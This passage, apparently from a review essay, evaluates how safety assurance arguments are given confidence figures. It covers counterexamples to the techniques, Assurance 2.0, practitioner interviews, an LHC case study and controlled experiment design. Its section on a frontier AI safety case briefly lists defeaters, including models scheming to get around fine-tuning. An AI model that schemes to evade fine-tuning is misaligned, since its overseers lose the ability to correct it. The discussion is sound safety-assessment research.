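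| Zeng and colleagues | Very low confidence in one of four safety requirements | Belief at "very high" falls from 98.8% to 97.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Confidence that the hazard list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1% | Confidence in safety falls from 90.0% to 86.4% |

The lack of counterexamples to the other three techniques is no evidence in their favour, because a proposer can avoid this kind of test by publishing too little. Neither Guo nor Guiochet and colleagues had published an example complete enough to reproduce. Hobbs and Lloyd's example could be reproduced in part, but Graydon and Holloway could not tell what some of its claims meant. For instance, one node concerned whether information for developing an application was available, and they didn't know how true that had to be before development could go ahead, so any variation they invented might have been an unfair use of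 the technique.

### One failed proof among twenty-one hazards

The counterexample to the technique of Ayoub and colleagues shows how averaging can hide a serious problem. Graydon and Holloway took a small published argument and extended it to twenty-one hazards. Engineers have eliminated twenty of them by design, and a formal proof supports each elimination. The analyst divides the total of 1 for each proof into 0.800 for sufficient, 0.100 for insufficient and 0.100 for uncertain. The last hazard has a limit of one in a million on its probability, and a combination of fault analysis and testing gives that claim a sufficiency of 0.815. The technique then averages over the hazards with equal weights:

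(20 × 0.800 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose somebody entered the wrong premises into the software that checked the twentieth proof, so the proof does not show what it was meant to show. The analyst lowers its sufficiency to 0.050 and raises its insufficiency to 0.900. The average becomes

(19 × 0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

Ayoub and colleagues don't state an exact test for accepting an argument, but they reject one whose uncertainty is very high relative to its sufficiency. With an uncertainty of 0.096, this argument passes by that standard, although there is almost no evidence that one hazard is under control. If there were a hundred hazards instead of twenty-one, the same failed proof would lower the average by less than 0.01.

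A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because a system with evidence of 0.765 for every hazard would have the same overall figure as this one, and any threshold that rejected one would reject both. The average discards the information an assessor needs to tell them apart. Graydon and Holloway do not consider this fatal, because an engineer can still investigate the failed proof separately. They worry that someone might skip that investigation because the overall figure is good.

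Cyra and Górski's technique has the opposite fault to averaging because it multiplies belief across hazards when all of them must be under control. In one of the NASA examples, an assessor is certain about four of twenty hazards, has very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about three. The technique gives very low confidence in the whole system, the same grade as when one hazard has almost no support and the assessor is certain about the rest. Any threshold that rejected the system with the nearly unsupported hazard would also reject the system with small doubts about many hazards.

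### The same hazards under fewer headings

Graydon and Holloway then merged hazards 1 to 19 into a single, broader hazard without changing the system, its controls or the evidence. They report that sufficiency drops from 0.765 to 0.079 and uncertainty rises to 0.868, which makes an acceptable argument unacceptable.

The figure of 0.079 appears to be a slip. Three hazards remain on the list, so the technique's formula gives

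(0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555

Dividing the same sum by 21 gives 0.079. With the right divisor, uncertainty is only 0.075, and the argument would probably still pass. This makes the counterexample weaker than the memorandum claims, but relabelling the hazards still changes sufficiency by 0.21. A similar test of Yamamoto's technique does not have this error. In that test, merging nine of ten hazards lowers the rating from 1.85 to 1.25, which changes the verdict from "strongly satisfied" to "satisfied".

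Counterexamples of this type have an advantage over the failed proof because they show an error without requiring a judgement about the correct figure. A critic who says 0.765 is too high for a system with an uncontrolled hazard has to make that judgement. But if two descriptions of one system deserve the same figure and a method gives 0.765 for one and 0.555 for the other, at least one figure is off by 0.105 or more. Similarly, in the SERENE result, expected harm is about a million times as high when the most frequent failure is the catastrophic one as when it is trivial. The network treats both systems alike because it handles the frequency of failures separately from their severity.

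The merging example depends on two assumptions. First, it gives the merged hazard the same 0.800 as each separate one. If these figures are probabilities and the proofs are independent, the chance that all nineteen are valid is only about 1.4%, so 0.800 is right only if the proofs are either all valid or all invalid. Second, it gives the merged hazard the same weight as each of the others. Giving it nineteen times the weight would restore 0.765. Graydon and Holloway reply that the proposers used equal weights whenever they gave weights for an argument over hazards, and offered no other guidance on choosing them. Better weights would make the result independent of the labels, but the failed proof would still have almost no effect.

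### The defence that these are corner cases

A defender of the technique could accept every counterexample and still say that it is accurate in most cases. This is a claim that the technique is better on average, and only empirical studies can support it.

A made-up example shows what such studies would have to measure. Suppose unaided judgement has an expected loss of 10 per system. A technique has an expected loss of 6 for 95% of systems, and a higher loss for the 5% in which good evidence hides a serious gap. The technique is better on average if its expected loss on those 5% is below 86, since 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 86 = 10. The counterexamples suggest that this loss could be high, but they don't show whether it is 20 or 200, whether such systems make up 5% of the total or 0.1%, or how often an engineer using unaided judgement would overlook the same gap.

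But not all nine counterexamples look like corner cases. A long hazard list with one weak entry must be fairly common, and finding that entry is a large part of an assessor's job. Two incompetent engineers with perfect records are probably much rarer. Estimating these frequencies from a sample of real arguments would be an easy first step towards testing the defence, and it wouldn't require waiting for accidents.

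Graydon and Holloway argue that a number no more accurate than a verbal grade can be more dangerous, because its apparent precision may lead readers to trust it too much. This is their answer to another possible defence, that regulators must assess confidence somehow and so may as well use the techniques that exist.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's method

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say the method they present in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* is immune to all of these counterexamples, and they repeat the claim in a revision with the same title (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026). Assurance 2.0 is their approach to writing and reviewing assurance cases. Before anyone calculates confidence, reviewers must resolve the defeaters, or show that any remaining doubts pose negligible risk, and judge the argument logically sound. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as an assessor's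 subjective probability that a claim is true. Doubt is 1 minus confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method multiplied the confidence in all the lower claims or, more cautiously, added up the doubts. They no longer recommend either as a general rule because the top claim always ended up with very low confidence. With a hundred lower claims at 99% each, multiplying gives 37% confidence in the top claim, and adding the doubts gives zero confidence. Their new method chooses a rule according to how the lower claims relate to each other. They illustrate the rules with three claims at 90%, 85% and 80%.

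| Relation between the lower claims | Rule | Confidence in the upper claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55.0% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the ones before it | Product of conditional probabilities (90%, 89% and 95%) | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk (50%, 30% and 20%) | Weighted average | 86.5% |
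| They remove the same doubts | Highest confidence | 90.0% |
| They remove doubts independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

Some of these rules are Fréchet bounds, which limit the probability of a combination when nobody knows how its parts depend on each other. If claims A and B have probabilities a and b, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

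Bloomfield and Rushby use the "or" limits when two lines of evidence each remove some of the doubt about a claim. If testing and code analysis each give 49% confidence, together they give between 49% (if they remove the same doubts) and 98% (if they remove entirely different ones), with 74% if they are independent.

They apply the rule for claims that build on each other to an AI safety case from Barrett and colleagues. The top claim is that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer must detect a new type of cyberattack (48%), then revise the safety case (81%), then take the system offline (56%). Each figure already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying them correctly gives about 22% confidence in the top claim. Adding the doubts about each step would have given a total doubt of 115%, and therefore zero confidence.

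### How the method escapes the counterexamples

The method avoids the problem of the failed proof because reviewers check the argument before anyone calculates a figure. A reviewer would not accept a claim with 5% confidence as true, so the argument would go back for correction and get no figure. The arithmetic alone would not prevent the problem, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. Their rule for separate parts of the risk is a weighted average, which would give the same 0.765 with equal weights.

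The review also protects less against moderate weakness. If a reviewer accepts one claim at 60% confidence alongside twenty others at 80%, the average falls by less than one percentage point. Bloomfield and Rushby say the calculation helps to identify such claims, but the top figure hardly changes, so an assessor would have to look at the individual figures to notice them.

Bloomfield and Rushby dismiss the merging problem as contrived. With equal weights, their rule gives 72.5% for two claims at 95% and 50%, but 90.9% if someone splits the stronger claim into ten claims at 95% each. They reply that real arguments divide naturally, and that dividing a claim would change the confidence in its pieces. For example, ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than the whole campaign. Their formula answers the problem better than this reply does, because it weights each claim by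 its share of the risk. If the stronger claim covers half the risk, each of its ten pieces covers 5%, and the result stays at 72.5%. The problem arises only if an analyst uses equal weights when the shares are unequal.

The arithmetic does help when the hazard list is incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a condition on the whole step, so they multiply confidence in the hazard claims together by confidence in completeness. If the first is 90%, confidence in safety is 89.9% when confidence in completeness is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%. At the 0.1% in the NASA memorandum, confidence in safety would be 0.09%, whereas the technique of Zhao and colleagues gave 86.4%. (Bloomfield and Rushby quote the NASA figure as 0.01%, which gives 0.009%.)

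One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples shows another fault in this multiplication. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and code analysis gives 90%. If the two remove doubts independently, the combined figure is 99.5%. The assessor is 90% confident that they are independent enough, so the method multiplies 99.5% by 90% and gives about 89.5%. Adding favourable evidence from code analysis has therefore reduced confidence below the 95% that testing alone provided. If the two overlapped completely, the assessor would still have 95%, so a proper average, weighting the two possibilities at 90% and 10%, is about 99%.

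This happens because multiplying treats the upper claim as false whenever the condition fails. But a system with an incomplete hazard list may still be safe, because the missing hazard may never cause harm. If half of the systems with incomplete lists are safe, the method's 76.5% for 85% confidence that the list is complete should be 84%. The method's figure is therefore a lower limit. That caution may suit a regulator, but the figure is badly calibrated if read as a probability.

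### What passing the tests can show

A method has to pass such tests before anyone relies on its figure alone, because a failure shows that the figure can mislead. But passing them is weak evidence that the method leads to better decisions. For example, the rule of reporting the lowest confidence among the lower claims passes the tests that most of the published techniques failed, and it requires no mathematics. It gives 0.05 for the argument with the failed proof, both before and after someone merges the other hazards, and it gives 0.1% when confidence in the hazard list is 0.1%. However, it gives the same figure whether one claim has 80% confidence or twenty do, so a critic could easily write a counterexample to it too. The number of known counterexamples to a method depends partly on how hard people looked for them, so it is a poor basis for ranking methods.

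Tests of the formula also don't measure how well people use it. For the three claims in Bloomfield and Rushby's illustration, the choice of rule alone moves confidence from 55% to 99.7%, a 150-fold difference in doubt. If two analysts disagree about whether the evidence is independent, they can reach opposite decisions from identical figures. The method will work in practice only if analysts usually choose the right rule, and counterexamples to the formula can't show whether they do. Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for the confidence figures and weights that the twelve techniques need as inputs, and Bloomfield and Rushby also rely on the judgement of assessors and other experts.

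Two of the studies that Graydon and Holloway recommend would address these points. One tests whether several analysts reach similar figures when given the same argument. The other tests whether a technique produces similar figures for several different but acceptable arguments about the same system, since engineers never write identical ones. They also suggest comparing confidence with accident records. Neither of the first two studies requires knowing whether the system is safe, but both can show only that a technique is consistent, and a consistent technique could still be wrong.

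A fair trial of Bloomfield and Rushby's method would also need to test its review for soundness separately, because any of the older techniques could adopt the same review, and the review might provide most of the benefit. The trial should compare the review alone, the review followed by the lowest-figure rule, and the review followed by the full calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report contains no such trial. They recommend the calculation as a supplement to review, mainly for comparing arguments and for deciding how much assurance effort a lower-risk component needs. These uses are more modest than approving a system based on a number, so a trial of them should measure a different outcome, such as whether teams that use the figures find more flaws for the same effort.

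### Stability, sensitivity and cost in Certus

Simon Diemert and Jens Weber developed Certus, a language in which assessors describe their confidence in graded terms and write the rules for combining it. Certus represents the grades as fuzzy sets, so a level of confidence can belong partly to "medium" and partly to "high". In addition to a worked example, they analysed the method's stability, sensitivity and scalability.

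Stability analysis tests whether small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the result, and sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs affect the result most. Both can reveal faults. If a slight change of wording turned "high" confidence into "low", nobody should rely on the method. But more stability is not always better. The technique of Ayoub and colleagues was flawed because its result barely changed when a proof failed. An analyst needs independent evidence of how much a change affects the chance of failure to know how much the result should change.

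Scalability matters because full-sized arguments are long. Zhao and colleagues' technique requires twelve nodes, nine probabilities and a table for every step of reasoning, so an argument with a thousand steps would need nine thousand probabilities. One way to estimate the work is to count the decisions a method requires and multiply by the time each takes. If one method requires three decisions per node, another requires six, and each decision takes 30 seconds, an argument of 400 nodes would take 10 hours with the first method and 20 with the second.

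The two methods do require different numbers of decisions, but the estimate in hours assumes that each decision takes 30 seconds. If decisions in the first method are harder and take a minute each, its advantage disappears. Timing a few analysts on a few dozen nodes with each method would replace this assumption with data. It would not show whether the faster method gives worse answers. If it does, the harm from those answers on a safety-critical system could easily outweigh the 10 hours saved.

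## What expert opinion and case studies can show

To find out whether engineers want a method, how many days it takes on a real system and whether anyone will keep using it, researchers usually survey or interview practitioners, or try the method once on a real system. Analysing the method's formula cannot answer these questions. Some researchers also present the results of these studies as evidence that the method gives better assessments. Supporting that claim requires a comparison with an alternative and a way to know which verdicts were right, and these studies seldom have either.

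### Asking experts whether a method is accurate

Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence*, asked safety experts about the approach, which combines an assessor's checklist answers into a grade of confidence in an item of evidence. They emailed a short presentation and a video of the software to practitioners they knew, asked them to tell colleagues, and posted the survey on LinkedIn. Nine people answered the questions, which followed the Technology Acceptance Model, a model that predicts whether people will adopt a tool from how useful and easy to use they think it is. Six agreed that the approach would lead to more accurate assessments, and five said they would use it if their organisation had it.

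In what appears to be a later round of the same survey, 21 safety experts saw a presentation and answered the question about accuracy. Graydon and Holloway report that four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight were neutral. The two doubt that this is much evidence of accuracy, partly because of response bias, a systematic gap between what respondents answer and what they believe. Study participants sometimes try to be "good subjects" by giving the answer they think the researchers want. Here respondents could infer that answer from the question, and in the first round some of them knew the researchers personally. Researchers can reduce the bias by hiding their hypothesis, but Graydon and Holloway found no mention of this being done.

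Even if the respondents answered sincerely, they were only giving opinions. They had watched a presentation and had no records of how often assessments made with or without the technique turned out to be right. Graydon and Holloway point out that accuracy might depend on details that a presentation can't show, such as how skilfully analysts choose weights. If experiments or field data had existed, the experts' opinions might have been a useful summary of them.

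A worked example in the 2014 report shows the kind of problem a survey can miss. Five of the nine respondents strongly agreed that the results were easy to interpret, but Nair and colleagues misreport two results in the example. An assessor's answers about a list of hazards combine to give 9.9% belief that the list's trustworthiness is "medium", 45.2% "high" and 28.1% "very high", with the rest uncommitted. Nair and colleagues report the median as "medium", but it is "high". They seem to have taken the middle one of the five belief figures (0, 0, 9.9, 28.1 and 45.2) instead of the middle of the distribution. They also describe the assessor's confidence as very low, at 9.9%. By their own definition, confidence is the total belief committed, which is 83.2%, or very high on their scale.

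The strength of 13 favourable answers out of 21 as evidence depends on how many experts would have approved of a method that doesn't work. Suppose 70% would approve after a good presentation of an accurate method, and 55% after an equally good presentation of an inaccurate one. Thirteen out of 21 is then about equally likely in both cases, so it is almost no evidence. Researchers could estimate the second percentage by showing a random half of the respondents a presentation of a method known to be inaccurate. This would measure how easily a presentation persuades experts, but it wouldn't measure the accuracy of the method being evaluated.

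### What practitioners use and what they distrust

Interviews are better suited to finding out what people do. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, in industries including cars, aviation, defence and rail. They had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. All 19 had used review by colleagues or independent assessors to gain confidence in a case, 12 had searched for defeaters, and nine had used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system.

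These counts help in designing trials because they show current practice. A new confidence method should have to beat review, because it would replace or supplement review. The interviews can also help researchers choose which outcomes to measure. Fourteen participants had used confidence assessment results to communicate with managers, customers and others, but only six had used them to support a decision to deploy a system. A trial that scored only decisions to accept or reject would miss the most common use.

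Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion. Few of them were speaking from experience.

| Experience of quantitative methods | Negative | Positive | No opinion | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had not heard of them | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Knew of them but had not used them on a real system | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Had used them on a real system | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
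| Unclear | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table is weak evidence that quantitative methods are inaccurate, and the survey by Nair and colleagues is weak evidence that one of them is accurate, because hardly anyone in either study had outcomes to judge by. The practitioners' reasons are more informative than the count. Some doubted that anyone could turn a qualitative judgement into a reliable number, and one expected trouble defending a figure such as 86% to a regulator. Researchers can test the first concern by checking whether different analysts give similar numbers for the same evidence.

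The barriers that participants named apply to confidence assessment in general. Thirteen mentioned the extra work, 12 a lack of usable guidance, ten the difficulty of interpreting the results and nine the subjectivity of the assessment. The extra work can make even an accurate method fail in practice, because nobody has time to fill in the numbers. Diemert and colleagues illustrate this work by counting inputs. For an argument with 500 nodes, one method based on Bayesian networks needs 1,000 numbers (two per node), and a recent one based on Dempster–Shafer theory needs between 1,500 and 2,000 (three or four per node).

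Seventeen participants said confidence assessment had had a positive impact on their projects, though three had also seen it have a negative impact on particular ones. None of them could observe how the same project would have gone without it. One participant described something closer to a comparison, in which an organisation that had written safety cases for several releases of a product searched for defeaters for the first time. It found about 25 problems it had previously missed, around 12 of them hard to fix. This is good evidence that the earlier safety cases had gaps, but weaker evidence for defeaters in particular, because a fresh review of any kind might have found many of the same problems.

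The researchers recruited participants from their own professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. The way researchers ask also affects the counts. Only six of the 19 participants mentioned wanting a "live" assurance case that changes with the system, whereas Doss and Kelly's 2016 survey about agile development reported 90% for a similar idea. Diemert and colleagues attribute the gap to the earlier survey's focus. Their own open questions can undercount, since a participant who had used checklists but didn't think of them during the interview would not be among the nine.

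### Assurance 2.0 applied to an AI safety case

Applying a method to a realistic case can expose difficulties that practitioners would not predict. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 to a published template for a safety case about cyber misuse. The template argues that an AI system is safe because it lacks the ability to help people carry out cyberattacks.

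Barrett and colleagues expanded part of the template into an argument that a developer would detect a new type of cyberattack, revise the safety case and take the AI system offline within a week. They assumed 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the evidence for these three steps only to illustrate the arithmetic, so any overall confidence calculated from those figures is not an estimate about a real developer.

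They proposed obtaining real figures with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, each told to play one of 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies estimated a probability in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted towards copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

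Barrett and colleagues checked the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans could have had more than six months of additional news. But good calibration doesn't require much ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and the panel's probabilities were less extreme than the humans'. A Brier score for both would have shown whether the panel's forecasts were better overall. The check also didn't compare the panel with simpler ways of using the same model. The panel could use up to 250 answers per question, so a fair test would compare it with a single answer and with a plain average of 250 independent answers.

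They then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in the cyber template were to hold. The panel gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the doubt that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning. Across ten runs, the standard deviation of each figure was between 4 and 7 percentage points, which Barrett and colleagues count as a benefit of the procedure. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but copies of one model probably share many of the same errors, so they could agree closely on a wrong answer. Success on Metaculus may not carry over either, because those questions have definite outcomes, while a defeater such as "Aggregated scores miss real capabilities" has no set date for being resolved.

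Some parts of the safety case were hard to quantify by any procedure. One claim depends on whether executives would take a profitable system offline. Another concerns new types of attack, whose harm nobody can estimate because nobody yet knows what they will be. The template calls for monitoring for them after release, but someone then has to estimate the risk that monitoring misses them, which raises the same difficulty. Barrett and colleagues also found that Assurance 2.0 gives no threshold for how much evidence is enough.

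High confidence in the whole argument was also hard to achieve. For a fragment with seven components, 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They suspect that claims about the future can't reach this level, at least in arguments where every component must hold.

These findings about feasibility are useful, and one application is enough to show that the difficulties exist. Barrett and colleagues leave it to further research whether the probabilities are useful enough to justify the effort. They still recommend techniques like Assurance 2.0, arguing that these will lead to better safety cases. Testing that claim would require comparing safety cases from teams that used the technique with those from similar teams that didn't.

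### An assurance case for the Large Hadron Collider

In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues went further and scored the result of a single application. They wrote an assurance case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, from its own beams. If a beam becomes unstable, the system diverts it into a block of graphite. Three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company that specialises in assurance cases, and a doctoral student built the argument from public documents. It had 506 nodes, 105 of them defeaters, and took 91.9 working days.

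The 92 days of effort are probably the most reusable result, because other teams can plan with that figure. Viger and colleagues call the effort negligible next to the ten years it took to build the collider and the roughly $200 million spent on its protection system. Almost any method would take little effort by that standard. An engineering manager would want to know what else the team could have found in the same time.

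The team measured usefulness in two ways. The first was whether the work identified doubts that the public documents did not detail. It identified ten, and CERN's experts confirmed that all ten were relevant. The ten may not have been new to CERN, whose engineers know far more about the machine than the public documents contain. When the team used the assurance case to suggest performance indicators for the protection system, CERN replied that it already tracked the corresponding measurements.

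The second measure was precision and recall, and three senior CERN experts supplied the ground truth. The experts accepted all 102 doubts that the team had classed as relevant, so precision was 100%. They identified six more that the team had missed or misclassified, so recall was 102 out of 108, or 94%. But the 108 doubts don't include any that both the team and the experts missed. If there were 50 of those, recall would be 65%. The experts may also not have been independent of the study, since three of the paper's authors work at CERN.

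By the team's classification, the public documents already detailed 63 of the doubts, so someone who copied those out would also have scored 100% on precision, and 58% on recall. The assurance case had higher recall, but the difference could be due to the method, the team's experience or three months of careful reading. Critical Systems Labs had also audited parts of the protection system between 2009 and 2012.

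Viger and colleagues state that comparing assurance cases with other approaches was outside the scope of their study, but they offer the study as a benchmark for such comparisons. They add that an assurance case is meant to bring together the results of techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis (which examines the ways each component can fail), not to replace those techniques. A suitable comparison would therefore give a second, similarly experienced team the same documents, failure analyses and 92 days, but no assurance case. CERN's experts could then judge a combined list of both teams' doubts without knowing which team had raised each one. This would still cover only one system and two teams, so a trial would have to repeat the comparison across many systems and teams to estimate an average.

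## Controlled experiments with human assessors

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose cases with known flaws, randomly assign assessors to use either the method or the baseline, and score both groups. Few people have done this for assurance methods. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) give the lack of controlled studies as one reason why nobody knows whether safety cases are worth their cost. They also mention the shortage of public examples and of funding for such research.

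### How to run one

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether searching for defeaters finds more flaws than its current checklist. It recruits 40 engineers and collects 20 safety arguments about systems like the ones it certifies. Experienced reviewers first correct the arguments as well as they can. The experimenters then plant one serious flaw in each of ten arguments and leave the other ten unchanged, so they can count false alarms as well as missed flaws.

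The result of an experiment can depend on which flaws the experimenter plants in the arguments. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon surveyed twenty papers that propose making assurance arguments more formal. Eleven of them suggest writing all or part of the content in formal logic, which software could then check. Software can detect formal fallacies, which are flaws in an argument's form, such as using the conclusion as a premise, but not informal fallacies, which depend on meaning. For example, given the premises that banks are next to rivers and that Desert Bank is a bank, a proof checker will accept that Desert Bank is next to a river. Graydon also reviewed the 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues had found in three safety arguments. In 16 of them the reasons did not suit the claim, in ten the language was ambiguous, and none was strictly formal. An experiment that planted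 only formal fallacies would therefore make the software look very effective, even though such fallacies may be very rare in real arguments.

Greenwell's two reviewers each missed fallacies that the other flagged, so the ten "clean" arguments probably contain flaws that nobody planted. If an engineer reports a flaw in one of them, a panel has to decide whether it is real before the report counts as a false alarm.

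The experimenters next assign engineers to methods at random. If engineers chose for themselves, the keenest might choose the new method, and their ability would make it look better than it is. In a parallel design, 20 engineers use the checklist and 20 search for defeaters. In a crossover design, all 40 engineers use both methods, on different arguments and in random order, and each engineer's two scores are compared. Suppose engineers' true detection rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and chance variation in each person's score on a set of arguments has a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the difference between methods is then 5.7 points in the parallel design and 2.2 in the crossover. The parallel design would need 260 engineers to match the precision of the crossover with 40, although each engineer in the crossover does twice the work.

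The main danger in a crossover trial is carry-over. An engineer who has learnt to search for defeaters may keep doing so after switching to the checklist, which makes the checklist look better than it is. Comparing only the first half of each engineer's work avoids this, but it turns the crossover into a parallel trial.

Both groups should have the same amount of training and time. If only the defeater group attends a two-hour lecture on how safety arguments fail, any advantage may come from the lecture. The engineers will know which method they are using, but the experimenters can avoid revealing which one they hope will win. The graders should not know which method produced a report. Since a list of defeaters looks different from a completed checklist, someone should copy all the findings into one format before grading.

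Each engineer should decide whether to accept the argument, point to any flaw, and state a probability that the decision is right. The probability matters because a method can raise confidence without improving decisions. Suppose both groups decide correctly 70% of the time, but engineers using the checklist state 72% confidence and those using the new method state 90%. The share of correct decisions would show no difference between the methods, but the Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.21 for the checklist and 0.25 for the new method. Always stating 50% would also score 0.25.

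### Agreement between assessors, and harmless changes

The two consistency tests that Graydon and Holloway recommend don't need known flaws, so researchers can run them before a full trial. The first test gives several analysts the same argument. Disagreement is more informative than agreement here because, as Graydon points out, if analysts report very different values, at least some of them must be wrong.

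Researchers should compare the disagreement between analysts with the differences between the arguments themselves. Suppose analysts' figures for one argument have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, while the average figures for different arguments have a standard deviation of 5. Then 5² / (5² + 10²), or 20%, of the variance in the figures comes from the arguments, and the other 80% depends on who did the analysis. Averaging four analysts' figures would raise the arguments' share to 50%, but would take four times as many analyses. Researchers should run the same test on unaided judgement, because a technique with a standard deviation of 10 points may still improve on unaided engineers' figures with a standard deviation of 20.

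The other test is whether harmless changes alter the result. Experimenters can collect arguments that different engineers wrote for the same system, or make the changes themselves, for instance by merging hazards or rewriting a diagram as text.

A technique that always gives the same answer passes both tests, so experiments should also include harmful changes, such as removing the evidence for one hazard, and compare their effects with those of harmless changes. Ayoub and colleagues' technique would do badly in this comparison, because merging nineteen hazards lowered its figure about six times as much as an invalid proof did. An assessor who saw only that the figure had dropped would have more reason to suspect a harmless edit than an invalid proof.

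### Cyra and Górski's experiment

Cyra and Górski ran one of the few experiments on a confidence technique, described in *Support for argument structures review and assessment*. For each premise, an assessor chooses a decision on a four-step scale from "rejectable" to "acceptable", and a level of confidence in that decision on a six-step scale from "lack of confidence" to "for sure". The technique then calculates a decision and a confidence level for the conclusion, using rules that depend on the kind of argument. The experiment covered three kinds: arguments with several independent lines of support (A), arguments whose premises each cover part of the conclusion (C), and arguments in which every premise is necessary (NSC).

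Thirty-one master's students in information technology attended a two-hour lecture and then split into three groups, one for each rule. Each student received five short arguments. For each argument, the experimenters supplied ten randomly chosen sets of ratings for the premises (or for the separate lines of support), and the student rated the conclusion for each set. Each student therefore made 50 ratings, and later repeated ten of them.

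"Consistency" was the root-mean-square difference between a student's original and repeated ratings, and "accuracy" was the root-mean-square difference between a student's rating and the technique's result. In the table, a value of 1 equals one step on the scale. The last column is the consistency figure divided by √2.

| Rule and scale | Consistency error | "Accuracy" error | Random error in one rating |
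|---|---|---|---|
| A, confidence | 1.03 | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| A, decision | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| C, confidence | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| C, decision | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| NSC, confidence | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| NSC, decision | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Cyra and Górski judge the technique by too lenient a standard. They argue that it did as well as the data allowed, because its errors were about as large as the students' own inconsistency. But if a rating is a student's settled opinion plus a random error, the difference between two ratings contains two such errors, which makes it √2 times as large as one. A formula that reproduced every settled opinion perfectly would be off by only one such error, as shown in the last column. The technique came close to this minimum for NSC decisions, but in the other five rows its error was between 45% and 80% higher. Some of the excess must come from disagreement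 between students, which no single formula could match.

A more serious problem is that the "accuracy" error measures agreement between the students and the formula, and neither is a ground truth. Graydon and Holloway point out that people may generally assess such arguments incorrectly. If students give too much credit to an argument with one unsupported premise, a formula that does the same will score well. Cyra and Górski justified their technique by saying that people are bad at complex inference from uncertain sources, which makes human ratings an odd standard for it. A defender could answer that people judge single steps well and go wrong only over long chains of reasoning. Testing that defence would require longer arguments with known answers and an unaided comparison group.

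The experimenters also used the students' ratings to build the formula they were testing. The technique turns verbal grades into numbers, and for each rule they chose six constants that made its results match the ratings as closely as possible. These constants fit the quirks of these particular students and arguments, so the error on new ones would probably be larger. Graydon and Holloway suggest cross-validation, in which researchers fit the constants to part of the data and test them on the rest. The data should be split by argument, because there were hundreds of ratings per rule but only five arguments. Fitting to four arguments and testing on the fifth would be much more informative than holding back a random fifth of the ratings. Leaving out whole students as well would show whether the constants suit other people.

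The analysis used only 24 of the 31 questionnaires, with eight for the A rule, ten for C and six for NSC. The experimenters excluded the rest because some students had not answered everything, one had cheated on the repeated ratings, and others had given ratings that seemed unreasonable, such as high confidence in a conclusion despite high confidence that its premises could be rejected. Such answers are probably mistakes, but removing them also removes some of the largest disagreements with the formula. A trial of unaided judgement would have to count these mistakes, because real assessors make them too.

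Even as a measure of agreement, the errors are hard to interpret without a baseline. If students' confidence ratings were spread evenly over the six steps, always guessing the middle would give an error of 1.71, and the technique's 0.90 to 1.10 would be a clear improvement. But if most ratings fell on two or three neighbouring steps, always guessing the same value might do as well as the technique. A plain average of the premises' ratings would be a more demanding baseline.

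### Notation and confirmation bias

Critics of safety cases worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe may overlook signs that it isn't. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation engineers use for a safety argument influences its structure. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), a paper from the software company BlackBerry QNX, cites that experiment as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation, the most common way of drawing safety arguments, leads to confirmation bias.

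The experiment measured the structure of the argument, which is at best indirect evidence of whether an assessor reaches the right verdict. Engineers might write fewer counterarguments in one notation, but reviewers might find the missing ones just as easily. Researchers could test verdicts by having engineers write arguments in randomly assigned notations for a system with a planted hazard, then counting how many of the arguments help a reviewer find it.

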